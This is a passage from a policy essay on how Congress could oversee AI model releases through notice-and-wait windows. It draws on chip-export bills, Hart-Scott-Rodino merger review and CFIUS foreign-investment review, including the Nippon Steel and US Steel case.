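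Later versions differed on the joint resolution, the part that matters most for legislators' power. In April, Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) with Elizabeth Warren and four other senators from both parties. It kept the notice and the wait but dropped the joint resolution. In June, Mast offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would add the measure to the annual defense bill and restore the resolution.

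| Version | Wait before a license | Joint resolution to block | Fast track in the resolution clause | Separate ban on top chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | 30 days | Yes | Yes | No |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | 30 days, or 60 for summer notices | No | No | Yes |
| House amendment, June 2026 | 30 days, or 60 for summer notices | Yes | No | Yes |

The longer summer wait applies to notices that Commerce sends between July 10 and September 7, so Commerce cannot use up the window during the August recess. The arms sales law has no such protection.

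Under the Senate bill, legislators who disliked a license would have 30 days' warning but no special procedure for acting on it. They could introduce an ordinary bill, which Senate leaders could decline to bring up. The June amendment specifies a joint resolution but doesn't fast-track it, so opponents of a resolution could delay it past the deadline. The only license details the amendment allows in a resolution are the number and type of chips and the identity of the buyer. That limit probably protects business secrets, but it would prevent Congress from stating in the resolution which license condition it found inadequate.

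In July the measure entered the Senate's version of the defense bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that the ban on the most advanced chips had shrunk from two years to 18 months, and that the administration had not yet publicly stated its view. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes the act as writing Trump's own export restrictions into law. *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (WBIW, 2026) lists certification to Congress before Commerce approves licenses for less advanced chips, but no power for Congress to block those licenses.

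On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) wrote the next day, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, Faisal describes an 18-month Blackwell ban and a 30-day window for Congress to block other licenses, but not the procedure for blocking one. The package is not yet law, and the window's value will depend on whether the final text provides for a joint resolution and a way to force a vote on it.

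Even with both, the window would have the same weakness as the one for arms sales. Commerce would send Congress only licenses it wanted to approve, so the president would probably veto any resolution against them. The Blackwell ban doesn't have this problem. Once it is law, legislators don't have to act to stop a sale, and a president who wanted to allow one would need Congress to change the law.

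Congress may get the ban past the president because the ban is part of a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. To reject the chip measures, the president would have to veto the whole bill. A resolution against a single license doesn't give Congress that leverage, because it contains nothing else that the president wants. Legislators with strong views about AI releases might achieve more by attaching general conditions to a must-pass bill than by objecting to releases one at a time.

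Nvidia's behavior is some evidence of anticipation. In 2025 the company lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the defense bill. On November 30, 2026, with the new measures close to passage, Nvidia announced that it would require specialized cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for government audits. One of the bills in the package would require location tracking or inventory monitoring of exported chips. The timing is consistent with Nvidia adjusting to a law it expected, but the company also faced a Senate hearing on smuggling that week and may have acted for that reason. Either way, it was responding to Congress's power to write general rules and question executives in public, and Congress can do both without an objection window.

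The new window might also produce little evidence at first. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under license and has told investors not to expect revenue from China, so Congress may have few licenses to review.

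## Setting the clock: what merger review shows

Merger review also begins with a 30-day wait, and it provides much better evidence than arms sales do about how private companies respond to one. Companies give notice of about 2,000 deals a year, and economists have studied what happens when deals fall outside the rule.

### Why Congress made mergers wait

Before 1976, companies could complete a merger and fight the government over it later. Wollmann explains in *How to Get Away with Merger* that rivals often merged quietly, hoping their businesses would be too entangled to separate by the time officials noticed. Senator Philip Hart complained in 1975 that the FTC and the Justice Department could learn of pending mergers only by reading the press.

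Even when the government noticed a merger, undoing it could take years. After El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, the case lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times, according to Stapp (2019) in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*. By the time a court rules, the buyer may have dismissed key employees, sold facilities and ended research programs. Representative Peter Rodino, the main House sponsor of the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, compared breaking up a completed merger to "trying to unscramble an omelet", as quoted in *Merger Antitrust Law* (Collins, 2026), course notes for Georgetown law students.

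A court can at least order a merged company to sell a factory, but it can't recall published model weights. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but perhaps too late, because a model that is good at hacking might do most of its damage in the first few weeks. A bad merger does its damage over years, through higher prices.

### From filing to closing

In 2026 a buyer must generally give notice if the deal will leave it holding more than $133.9 million of the other company's shares and assets. The government adjusts this threshold every year. The review then goes as follows:

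1. The buyer and the seller each file a form with both the FTC and the Justice Department. The waiting period usually starts once both have filed.
2. If either agency wants to investigate, the two agree on which of them will do it. They have 30 calendar days, or 15 for a cash tender offer (a public offer to buy shareholders' stock for cash) or a bankruptcy sale.
3. Before the period ends, the investigating agency can end the wait early, let it run out or demand more information in a second request.
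4. After a second request, the companies can't close the deal until both have "substantially complied" and another 30 days have passed.
5. The agency then settles with the companies, sues them or lets the deal go ahead.

Neither agency can block a merger without persuading a federal court to issue an injunction. If neither acts, the companies can complete the merger. The agencies, state attorneys general and private parties can still challenge it afterwards under the same legal standard, although Collins notes that they rarely do.

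The second request gives the agency most of its control over timing. The agency can send each company only one, and must do so before the first 30 days end, so it asks for almost everything it might need, including years of internal files. The companies have no legal duty to answer, but the waiting period cannot end until they do.

The law doesn't define substantial compliance. The FTC has historically held that the final 30 days never began if a response was deficient. Companies can argue that explaining any gaps is enough to start the clock, which would leave the agency to seek a court order. No court has decided the question. When the FTC disputed Blockbuster's compliance in 2005, during a hostile bid for Hollywood Video, the agency quickly settled for a short extension. Collins, who was Blockbuster's lead lawyer, says the companies' main source of leverage is the ability to force such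 a dispute into court.

Agencies can also get more time without a second request. The FTC holds that nobody can extend the first 30 days by agreement, so staff who need longer may suggest that the buyer withdraw its form and file again. Refiling starts a new 30-day period, and the buyer pays no new fee if it refiles within two business days.

Later in an investigation, the agency usually asks for a timing agreement, in which the companies promise not to close the merger for perhaps 30 or 60 days after the legal waiting period ends. Companies usually agree, because if they refuse, the agency may stop discussing a settlement and prepare to sue.

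In July 2026 the Justice Department published a model timing agreement with a faster option. Under that option, the merging companies first hand over only the documents most likely to be decisive. Senior officials meet the companies within 21 days and decide within another 14 whether to close the investigation, narrow it or demand the remaining documents. In exchange, the companies give up the right to take certain disputes to court first, a condition Collins calls "a deal-breaker". Reviews were already getting faster, according to data from the law firm Akin (2026).

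Early termination lets harmless deals close before the 30 days are up, but only if the agencies choose to grant it. The FTC and DOJ granted 1,107 of 1,507 requests in fiscal 2019, none of 780 in 2023 and 265 of 911 in 2025, according to their *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. If an AI rule let an agency end the wait early, officials could reward a favored developer with a faster launch, and they could also cut short the time legislators have to object. Congress should therefore keep its full objection period even if the agency finishes its own review early.

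Companies that close early or don't file face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 a day. The penalty also applies to "gun jumping", when the buyer starts running the other company before the wait ends. XCL Resources, Verdun Oil and EP Energy agreed to pay $5.6 million to settle such a case. The government is also suing the investment firm KKR, alleging that it altered and withheld documents in its filings. KKR faces a maximum penalty of over $650 million.

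The standard rate would be too low for an AI developer. Thirty days of penalties would come to about $1.6 million, or 0.03% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year. It would be better to set the penalty as a share of revenue. The rule would also need its own ban on gun jumping, to cover a developer that sells access to "testers" during the wait.

### What the notice must contain

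A longer merger form took effect on February 10, 2025. The agencies wanted more information at the start so they could spot problems within the first 30 days. A federal court in Texas struck down the form a year later. *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that, by the FTC's account, the form more than tripled the time and expense of filing, and that the court found the agency had not shown the form was "necessary and appropriate", as the statute requires.

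Companies now file on the earlier, nearly 50-year-old form, though the agencies still accept the newer one. The FTC appealed, but the appeals court has paused the case until December 31, 2026, while the agencies work on a replacement, according to Gibson Dunn's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule* (2026).

An AI agency that wrote its own notice form could face the same kind of lawsuit. Congress can reduce this risk by listing the notice's essential contents in the statute, such as the exact model version, the safety test results and the planned access. The agency could then fill in the details, and less would be lost if a court rejected them.

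Merger filings are confidential and exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Pre-Merger Review and Challenges Under the Clayton Act*. Companies would probably demand the same protection for test results that describe how to misuse a model. An AI statute should state expressly that keeping information from the public doesn't prevent its disclosure to Congress.

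### What happens to 2,000 notices

The figures below are for the year to September 2025.

| Stage | Deals | Share of eligible deals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reported | 2,006 | |
| Eligible for a second request | 1,944 | 100% |
| Assigned to one agency for an initial investigation | 189 | 9.7% |
| Received a second request | 41 | 2.1% |

The agencies took action against 18 transactions that year, including two that companies had not reported under the act. They litigated five and settled five through consent agreements. Companies abandoned four deals and restructured the other four after officials raised concerns. So in 13 of the 18 cases, the agencies got the deal changed or dropped without a contested lawsuit.

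The agencies themselves decide which abandoned deals to count, and they have an interest in showing Congress that their work matters. Still, companies changed their plans after an official objected, which fits the definition of leverage.

Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can produce a concession. In March 2025 the FTC sued to stop the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices. The court ruled against the FTC, but the lawsuit had prompted the defendants to sell part of a competing coatings business.

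Filings are still arriving at a similar pace. Companies reported 260 deals in November 2026, up from 202 in October (Robinson 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260*). In November, the FTC and 13 states announced a suit to block the veterinary supplier Covetrus from buying a competitor for $3.5 billion.

Officials can bargain this way because each agency can sue on its own. Legislators would have bargaining power closer to the agencies' if the statute let a court stop a release that broke a clear safety standard, and if committees could ask the agency, on the record, to bring such a case. The agency would still be part of the executive branch and could refuse, but it would have to explain why.

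### Does having to give notice change what companies do?

In 2001, Congress raised the minimum deal size for reporting a merger from $15 million to $50 million. This created a useful experiment because the antitrust standard stayed the same, but the government became much less likely to hear about the newly exempt deals.

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) used this change to test whether notification deters mergers between competitors. The study, which covers 1994 to 2011, measures how much mergers within the same industry increased relative to other mergers among deals that no longer needed a notice. It then subtracts the equivalent change among larger deals, which still needed one, to remove the effects of a general merger boom or a general shift toward buying competitors.

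*Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (Wollmann, 2018) reports that, in the newly exempt group, average yearly notices fell from 1,732 before the change to 5 after it, and average yearly investigations fell from about 160 to 12. Exemption led to an estimated 324 additional same-industry mergers a year. The increase was about a fifth when deals above $150 million are excluded.

This is much better evidence of anticipation than anything in the arms sales record. Companies had avoided some mergers because they expected an investigation, and went ahead once they no longer expected one. A count of blocked mergers would barely have shown this, since the agencies blocked an average of 13 a year before the change and 9 after it.

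Stapp accepts that the threshold affected the number of mergers but disputes what that means. Wollmann counted two companies as competitors if they shared a broad industry code, and these codes often cover far more than a real market. In 52 of 80 old price-fixing cases, the industry was at least 100 times larger than the market in the case. Stapp also notes that some of the extra mergers may have benefited customers, and companies may simply have been avoiding paperwork or mistaken lawsuits.

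The paperwork explanation is weak, because less paperwork should have increased all small mergers, not mainly those within the same industry. Stapp's other objections are stronger, and Wollmann agrees that the 2019 study can't show whether the extra mergers did more harm than good. A newer study, *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, also associates the change with more same-industry deals, but finds very different patterns in manufacturing and services.

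Wollmann's later work examines harm in one industry, kidney dialysis. About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and companies had to report only around half of these deals. When a reportable deal would have created a highly concentrated local market, the FTC forced the buyer to give up the clinic in almost 90% of cases. For equally worrying deals that were exempt from reporting, the rate was close to zero.

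After exempt purchases that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalization rate rose by 4 points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis deal would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million. This estimate depends on a model of how clinics and the FTC would have behaved, but the benefits are so much larger than the costs that moderate errors wouldn't change which is greater.

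Kepler, Naiker and Stewart looked for deals priced to avoid the threshold and found about 40% more deals than expected just below it (*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, 2023). Their 2021 post of the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog describes checks on an earlier version of this result. The cluster of deals below the threshold moved with it each year. It didn't appear around the following year's threshold, or among hotel and real estate deals, which are always exempt.

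The contracts suggest that buyers kept deals below the threshold by paying less up front and offering the seller's managers other benefits, such as a job after the sale or an earnout (a later payment that depends on how the business performs). An earnout is hard to value, so the buyer has some freedom to choose a figure below the threshold.

Wollmann had decided against this method because companies like round prices. The data included 293 deals at exactly $50 million, so a cluster there might have had nothing to do with the law. Since 2005, yearly adjustments have made the thresholds less round, so avoidance is easier to detect. The act forbids companies to manipulate a deal's value to avoid filing, but the later results suggest that this ban often fails.

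A threshold can also miss deals that nobody has disguised. *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* (Kepler, McClure and Stewart, 2024) attributes thousands of unreported acquisitions to accounting rules that leave most intangible property, such as a company's technology, out of its recorded assets. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2025) studied unreported mergers in which manipulation was unlikely and found less research spending and patenting after them than after reported ones. A compute threshold could similarly miss a small model with dangerous skills.

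These studies make it more plausible that developers will train models to just below an AI rule's threshold. A simple response would be to require a one-page notice, without a wait, for any model less than 20% below the threshold. Officials could then see whether models were clustering there and ask for tests of those that looked dangerous.

The studies can't show that a window for Congress would deter anyone. Merging companies feared an expert agency with a settled legal standard and a record of winning in court. If Congress had received the same notices and the agencies had not, the companies might have carried on as before. It would also be many years before researchers could repeat Wollmann's method on AI releases. The merger data contained thousands of deals a year, while an AI rule might produce 33 notices. Each new model also differs from the last in ways that would be hard to separate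 from the effect of the law.

### A fixed clock or one that stops

If the waiting period is fixed, everyone knows the earliest release date as soon as the developer gives notice. The developer can sign contracts and book computing capacity, and no official can prolong the wait to extract a favor. CFIUS reviews also follow fixed stages. Congress also benefits because a fixed period has a secure constitutional basis.

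The weakness of a short fixed period is that a developer can wait until day 29 to answer difficult questions, or not answer them at all. Merger practice also suggests that the period won't stay fixed, because agencies that run out of time negotiate for more through refiled forms and private agreements. Legislators may not know about these negotiations, so a period that is slightly too long may leave them better informed than one that is too short.

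Stopping the clock until the developer answers an information request gives it a reason to answer quickly, but the delay can be long. If an agency sends its request on day 28, the developer needs 45 days to answer and the law then adds another 30, the release can come no earlier than day 103. By then, competitors may have released newer models, and the developer might have been better off with a quick refusal that it could challenge in court.

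Legislators also have to decide who can stop the clock. Giving that power to an executive agency would let the president's officials delay a release without the evidence they would need to block it. A congressional committee with the same power would start to resemble the Washington airport board that a federal appeals court rejected.

An automatic rule avoids much of this problem. The statute would list what a complete notice contains, and the 30 days would start only when the developer had supplied it all. The count would restart if the developer replaced the model with a substantially different version. The agency could ask for missing items once, within the first week, and a court could quickly settle any dispute about whether the notice was complete. Legislators would have the evidence for the full 30 days, and the developer could control when that period began.

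### Calendar days or days in session

Merger review counts its waiting period in calendar days, which suits an agency that works all year. If a rule for AI releases did the same, developers could calculate the end date themselves, and nobody in Congress could change it. But the window for legislators to object could run out during a recess, as it can for arms sales.

If the law counts only days when Congress is in session, a recess can't use up the window. However, 30 session days would take ten weeks if both chambers met three days a week, and a window that opened at the start of August might not close until well into the fall. Congressional leaders would also gain influence over the release date, because they decide when the chambers meet. A Senate leader who disliked a company could lengthen its wait without holding a vote.

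A rule that combines calendar days and session days would probably work best. The period could last 30 calendar days, extended if necessary until both chambers had met on ten days since the notice, but never beyond 60 calendar days. In a normal month the session requirement would make little difference. In August the developer would wait longer, but it would know the latest possible end date and could plan its launch around the recess.

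### What silence should mean

If a developer can release a model unless the government objects in time, an overworked agency or a divided Congress can't block the model by neglecting it. Officials who want to stop a release have to say so, and the developer gets a decision it can answer and perhaps challenge. This default also suits the usual case, in which nobody finds a serious problem. In merger review, almost 98% of eligible deals never get a second request. OpenAI has proposed a similar default, which would permit release if the government missed its deadline.

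If silence allows the release, a dangerous model can reach users because nobody finished reading its test results. Developers may also gain by writing confusing notices or filing when officials are busy. If silence bars the release, these tactics stop working, and developers have a strong incentive to explain their models clearly. But officials can then block a model indefinitely without giving a reason, and a government shutdown would stop every release in the country.

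When reviewers fail to act on a notice, a rule can either permit release or bar it. Suppose the model is dangerous with probability *p*, releasing a dangerous model does harm *H*, and holding back a safe one does harm *D*. The expected harm is *p* × *H* if silence permits release and (1 − *p*) × *D* if silence bars it. Barring release is better only when *H* is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as large as *D*. If one model in 100 is dangerous, releasing a dangerous model would have to do more than 99 times as much harm as holding back a safe one.

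Nobody knows these numbers well, but *H* is clearly higher for published weights than for a hosted model. That is a reasonable argument for permitting hosted access by default and barring the publication of weights until an authority approves it. Developers of open models would object that the rule for weights is licensing, and they would be right. Requiring approval to publish weights would also expose the law to a stronger free speech challenge.

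The calculation leaves out how each default affects the reviewers. An agency that can block a model by doing nothing has little reason to hurry. Merger law deals with this by letting companies close their deal if the agency misses its deadline, though they have to keep waiting if they haven't answered a second request, which is the agency's demand for more information. An AI rule could treat delays the same way without demanding as much information as a second request does.

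Congress will usually be silent under either default, because resolutions are hard to pass. Legislators would have a better chance of using the window if the agency had to send them its test results by day 15. If the agency missed that date, the statute could automatically extend the window once, by 15 days, before the release went ahead. The executive could exploit the extension to delay a company it disliked, but only for about two weeks.

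## Negotiating conditions and reopening decisions: what CFIUS shows

When CFIUS finds a security risk in a foreign investment, it usually negotiates conditions with the companies and seldom asks the president to block the deal. It can also review a deal years after completion if the companies never notified it. An AI agency might want both powers over hosted models. Congress has no vote in a CFIUS case and normally hears about it after it is over, so these cases also show how much legislators can achieve without an objection window.

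### From a short form to the president

A case can go through four stages:

1. A declaration is a short form, generally no longer than five pages. CFIUS has 30 days to clear the deal, ask for a full notice, open a review itself or tell the companies that it can't decide on so little information.
2. A full notice starts a 45-day review once officials accept it as complete. Companies can skip the declaration and begin here.
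3. An investigation follows if the review leaves a security risk unresolved, and usually if a foreign government would control the American business. It lasts up to 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances.
4. If CFIUS refers the case to the president, he or she has 15 days to announce a decision.

A notice can take up to 120 days. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS gives a median of 91 days for cases that closed during an investigation.

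The CFIUS clock stops whenever Congress fails to fund the government. Three funding lapses between October 2025 and April 2026 stopped it for more than 120 days in total. A similar clause in an AI statute could allow a budget fight to delay a release for weeks, but without one the waiting period could expire while the reviewers were on furlough.

Most filings are voluntary, but the U.S. Code requires a declaration when an investor partly owned by a foreign government takes a substantial stake in an American business that handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS also requires one for many other investments in companies that make critical technology. Its regulations require parties to file these declarations at least 30 days before closing, so this part of the system is a notify-and-wait rule. In 2025, 51 of 140 declarations were mandatory.

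Companies that file voluntarily can legally close their deal during the review unless CFIUS suspends the deal. They usually wait, because the government might later make them undo it.

### Why companies file when they don't have to

Companies file voluntarily to get a safe harbor, which means that CFIUS normally can't reopen a deal it has cleared. It still can if the companies gave false or incomplete information, or if they materially breached a mitigation agreement (the binding conditions they accepted in return for clearance) and no other remedy is adequate. Under the U.S. Code (2014), the breach also had to be intentional. Congress has since removed that requirement, which makes the protection somewhat weaker.

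CFIUS can review a deal at any time if nobody notified the committee of it. In July 2025, for example, President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, an American maker of audiovisual equipment that Suirui had owned for about five years.

CFIUS looks for such deals in commercial databases, press reports, intelligence, public tips and what it calls congressional notifications. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases and looked more closely at 90. It opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. In two other cases, companies filed after officials contacted them but before a formal request. The chance that CFIUS discovers an ordinary deal is probably low, but a buyer with billions of dollars at stake may prefer a few months of review to years of uncertainty.

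### Two prohibitions among 207 notices

Of the 140 declarations in 2025, CFIUS cleared 92 and asked for a full notice in 36. The table shows what happened to the full notices, some of which appear in more than one row.

| Notices filed in 2025 | Number |
|---|---:|
| All notices | 207 |
| Went on to an investigation | 114 |
| Companies withdrew and refiled | 51 |
| Companies abandoned the deal over security concerns | 7 |
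| Companies abandoned the deal for commercial reasons | 3 |
| CFIUS cleared the deal with a mitigation agreement | 15 |
| President prohibited the deal | 2 |

Presidents have prohibited only 11 deals since 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service, and two of those orders never took full effect. But in 2025 alone, 22 notices ended in a mitigation agreement or in abandonment over security concerns. These companies changed or dropped their plans because the president could block the deals.

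Confidentiality probably adds to the pressure. CFIUS is not allowed to disclose that a company has filed, but the president must announce a decision publicly. A buyer that withdraws before the president decides avoids a public finding that it threatens national security.

The number of withdrawals is a poor measure of this power, because companies often withdraw a notice to restart the clock while they consider CFIUS's terms. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) sees growing enforcement in the 2025 figures, including more withdrawals and abandonments. Another firm, Clifford Chance (2026), attributes part of the rise in withdrawals and refilings to the long government shutdown that fall.

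CFIUS also has to check that companies keep their promises. At the end of 2025 it was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, but agencies made only 40 site visits that year. They had made 79 in 2024, according to Wiley Rein. Besides site visits, CFIUS relies on company reports, outside auditors and security officers inside the companies.

### Nippon Steel and US Steel

In December 2023, US Steel agreed to sell itself to Nippon Steel of Japan for $14.1 billion plus debt. Nippon promised to keep the company's name and its Pittsburgh headquarters, and to invest $1.4 billion in old plants. The main dates come from the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Timeline of Nippon Steel Acquiring U.S. Steel* and the White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*:

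- March 14, 2024. CFIUS received the companies' voluntary notice. On the same day, President Biden said US Steel should stay in American hands. Trump had already promised to block the sale if elected.
- August 31. CFIUS reportedly told the companies that the sale threatened the supply of steel to critical industries.
- September 18. CFIUS let them refile, which started a new 90-day period ending after the November election.
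- December 23. The committee's members couldn't agree, so they left the decision to Biden.
- January 3, 2025. Biden prohibited the sale.
- April 7. Trump, now president, ordered a new review.
- June 13. Trump allowed the sale on condition that the companies signed a national security agreement and kept to it.
- June 18. The sale closed, 461 days after the original notice.

The companies had tried to negotiate much earlier. In their lawsuit against Biden's order, they said they had submitted three draft agreements in the fall of 2024 (Los Angeles Times, 2025). While they sued, the order required them to report to CFIUS every week on their progress in abandoning the deal (Holland & Knight, 2025).

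Nippon's offer grew as the case went on. By May 2025, Nippon was reportedly pledging $14 billion in new investment, ten times its original figure. The final agreement required $11 billion by 2028 and, as Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025) noted, gave the government a "golden share", which carries special rights over U.S. Steel. The companies did not publish the agreement, but Fortune (2025) reported some of the terms they described. The government may appoint an independent director, and U.S. Steel needs its consent to close plants, move production abroad or change the headquarters.

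The delay benefited several parties. Biden, whom the steelworkers' union had endorsed, didn't have to decide before the election. The companies avoided a likely refusal in September and eventually dealt with a president willing to bargain, though they couldn't have counted on that. Trump obtained investment and control rights that neither a plain approval nor a refusal would have produced. US Steel's shareholders received about the price they had accepted in 2023, but had to wait for it.

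An AI developer could not wait 461 days for better terms, so it would have to accept the agency's terms sooner or give up the release. That would give an AI agency a stronger bargaining position than CFIUS has, and increase the risk that officials would ask for things unrelated to safety. The terms for US Steel already went partly beyond the worry about steel supplies. A promise to keep plants open addresses that worry, but the location of the headquarters has little to do with it. An AI statute could require officials to name the danger each condition addresses and send that explanation to Congress.

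### The Ralls ruling

In 2012 Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. It notified CFIUS only after the purchase. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects, and Ralls sued, partly because the government had not shown it the evidence.

A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. Before issuing such an order, officials must tell the company what they plan to do, show it the unclassified evidence and give it a chance to respond. They may keep classified evidence secret. The court did not question Obama's judgment that the wind farms were a security risk, and the parties settled the following year.

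Companies therefore have a right to answer the government's case, but the statute expressly excludes the president's findings from judicial review. Nippon Steel and US Steel tried to get around the exclusion by arguing that politics had settled the result in advance. Linklaters' *Biden Blocks Nippon Steel-US Steel* (2025) describes their complaint that Biden's public statements had "corrupted" the process. Trump's approval ended the dispute before a court could decide whether such prejudgment would be enough to overturn an order.

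A developer whose model is already on sale would have a claim much like Ralls's. An American company might also persuade a court to look at the evidence more closely than courts do in foreign investment cases.

### What Congress hears, and when

After clearing a deal, CFIUS sends a certified notice or report to the leaders of both chambers of Congress and of the responsible committees. If the deal involves critical infrastructure, the senators and representative from the American company's home state and district also get a copy. CFIUS can combine these reports and send them once a month. The law doesn't require a report at the end of an investigation if the case has gone to the president.

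Those members can ask for a briefing on a particular deal, but CFIUS has to give one only after it has finished the case. The confidentiality rules allow officials to tell Congress more during a review, so the delay is partly the executive's choice. CFIUS must also tell legislators, in the classified version of its annual report, if it recommended that the president block a deal.

Congress got much of this information after a dispute over ports. In January 2006, without a full investigation, CFIUS cleared DP World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, to take over operations at six American ports. Many legislators heard about the decision from the press and objected, and President George W. Bush threatened to veto any bill against the deal. On March 8 the House Appropriations Committee voted 62 to 2 to block the deal through a spending bill. The next day DP World said it would hand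 the operations over to an American owner.

Legislators clearly changed a private company's plans in this case, since the company conceded what they had demanded one day earlier. They had no objection window, and the executive had already approved the deal. The committee vote suggested that Congress had enough support to override a veto, which has rarely been true of resolutions against arms sales. But the public was unusually angry, and the company was foreign and wanted good relations with Washington. An AI release that few voters had heard of would be much less likely to produce a veto-proof majority.

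A 2006 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would have required an investigation of every deal that put an American business under a foreign government's control. Current law contains that rule, but senior officials can waive the investigation if the first review convinces them that the deal is harmless. The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 gave CFIUS a firm basis in statute and required it to certify its decisions to Congress, but did not give legislators the power to object to a deal.

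Pressure since then has mostly changed which deals CFIUS examines. In 2018 Congress extended CFIUS's authority to some minority investments and to land deals near military bases. After Treasury decided in 2022 that CFIUS couldn't review a Chinese company's land purchase near an Air Force base in North Dakota, members of Congress introduced bills to expand CFIUS's authority, and Treasury added more bases to the list of those near which CFIUS can review land deals. A 2024 spending law brought the agriculture secretary into cases about farmland.

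Legislators' influence is harder to establish in the US Steel case, where neither Biden's decision to block the sale nor its later approval can be confidently credited to Congress. Senators from both parties opposed the sale from the start, but so did the union and both parties' presidential candidates. Four House Republicans complained in November 2024 that politics had tainted the review, but Biden still blocked the sale.

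### Conditions on an AI release

Many CFIUS conditions have a close equivalent for a model that stays on the developer's servers. The committee's 2025 agreements limited who could use sensitive systems, required outside audits and required companies to get the government's consent before moving data. The table applies these kinds of conditions to AI.

| Tool | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
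| Staged access | Named partners first, then more users after agreed tests | Works only until a partner leaks a copy |
| Required safeguards | Developer keeps its request filters running | Users can remove the safeguards |
| Monitoring | Auditors inspect usage records and retest the live model | Officials have to look for signs of misuse |
| Recall | Developer suspends the model or restores an earlier version | Official downloads stop, but copies remain |

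The conditions for a hosted model should be specific enough for an auditor to check. For example, a condition could require that a filter keep blocking a fixed set of dangerous requests, which an auditor can test. "Prevent misuse" is too vague. Conditions should also expire when the developer retires the model, or an agency would soon be monitoring hundreds of obsolete agreements.

Repeat filers needn't submit everything each time. CFIUS is preparing to vet frequent investors in advance, through a program that Treasury expects to start in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). AI developers could similarly file details of their security and monitoring once a year and submit only the new test results with each release.

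The safe harbor is harder to copy. It attracts voluntary filings only because the government can undo deals that the parties didn't report, so a voluntary AI scheme would need a comparable power to withdraw models. It would also need wider grounds for reopening a clearance. If Anthropic had held a CFIUS-style clearance for Fable 5, the jailbreak that Amazon reported would not have justified reopening it, since a newly discovered flaw is neither a false statement nor a breach of an agreement. The Commerce Department could still have sent its export control letter, because a CFIUS clearance doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws.

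An AI statute could let the agency reopen a clearance if new evidence showed serious danger, and bar other agencies from circumventing the clearance using evidence the agency had already considered. In an emergency, the agency could suspend a hosted model at once, then give the developer written reasons within two days and a hearing within a week. Developers would get less certainty than CFIUS offers investors, but if notification were compulsory, the law wouldn't need a generous safe harbor to get them to file.

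The timing of the CFIUS reports is the main thing for legislators to change. A statute could require the agency to send committee leaders any draft agreement a week before signing it, and any recall order on the day it is issued. The leaders couldn't veto either, but they could question a weak safeguard or an irrelevant demand before the developer had committed to it. An agency in a hurry might resent the extra week, so the rule would need an exception for emergency fixes.

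Negotiating conditions and reopening decisions both work poorly once a developer has published a model's weights. By law, CFIUS may accept a mitigation agreement only if it expects the terms to be effective and can verify, monitor and enforce them. A promise about how strangers will use downloaded weights would not meet those requirements.

CFIUS has a similar problem with trade secrets, because making an investor sell its shares doesn't erase what the investor's engineers have learned. It therefore restricts access from the beginning, sometimes with interim measures before it has finished its review. The equivalent rule for AI would require a period of hosted access, perhaps 60 days, before a developer could publish the weights. Outside researchers could look for dangerous uses while the developer could still withdraw the model.

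Hosted access wouldn't reveal everything, because people who have the weights can retrain a model in ways that ordinary customers can't. Testers would also need to remove the safeguards and try to make the model more dangerous through fine-tuning. If they succeeded, the only reliable condition would be that the developer keep the weights private.

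## Getting the information and expertise to judge a model in time

When a developer gives notice of a release, it knows far more about the model than anyone who might object. Economists call this an information asymmetry. A waiting period gives others time to narrow the gap, but the developer's knowledge usually has to pass through outside evaluators and then executive officials before it reaches Congress, and in 2026 some of it was lost at each step.

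### From developer to evaluator

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can test frontier models before release only if developers agree. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute might not get the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release. It had dropped the request by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. On December 3, a minister told Parliament that the institute continues to test the most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

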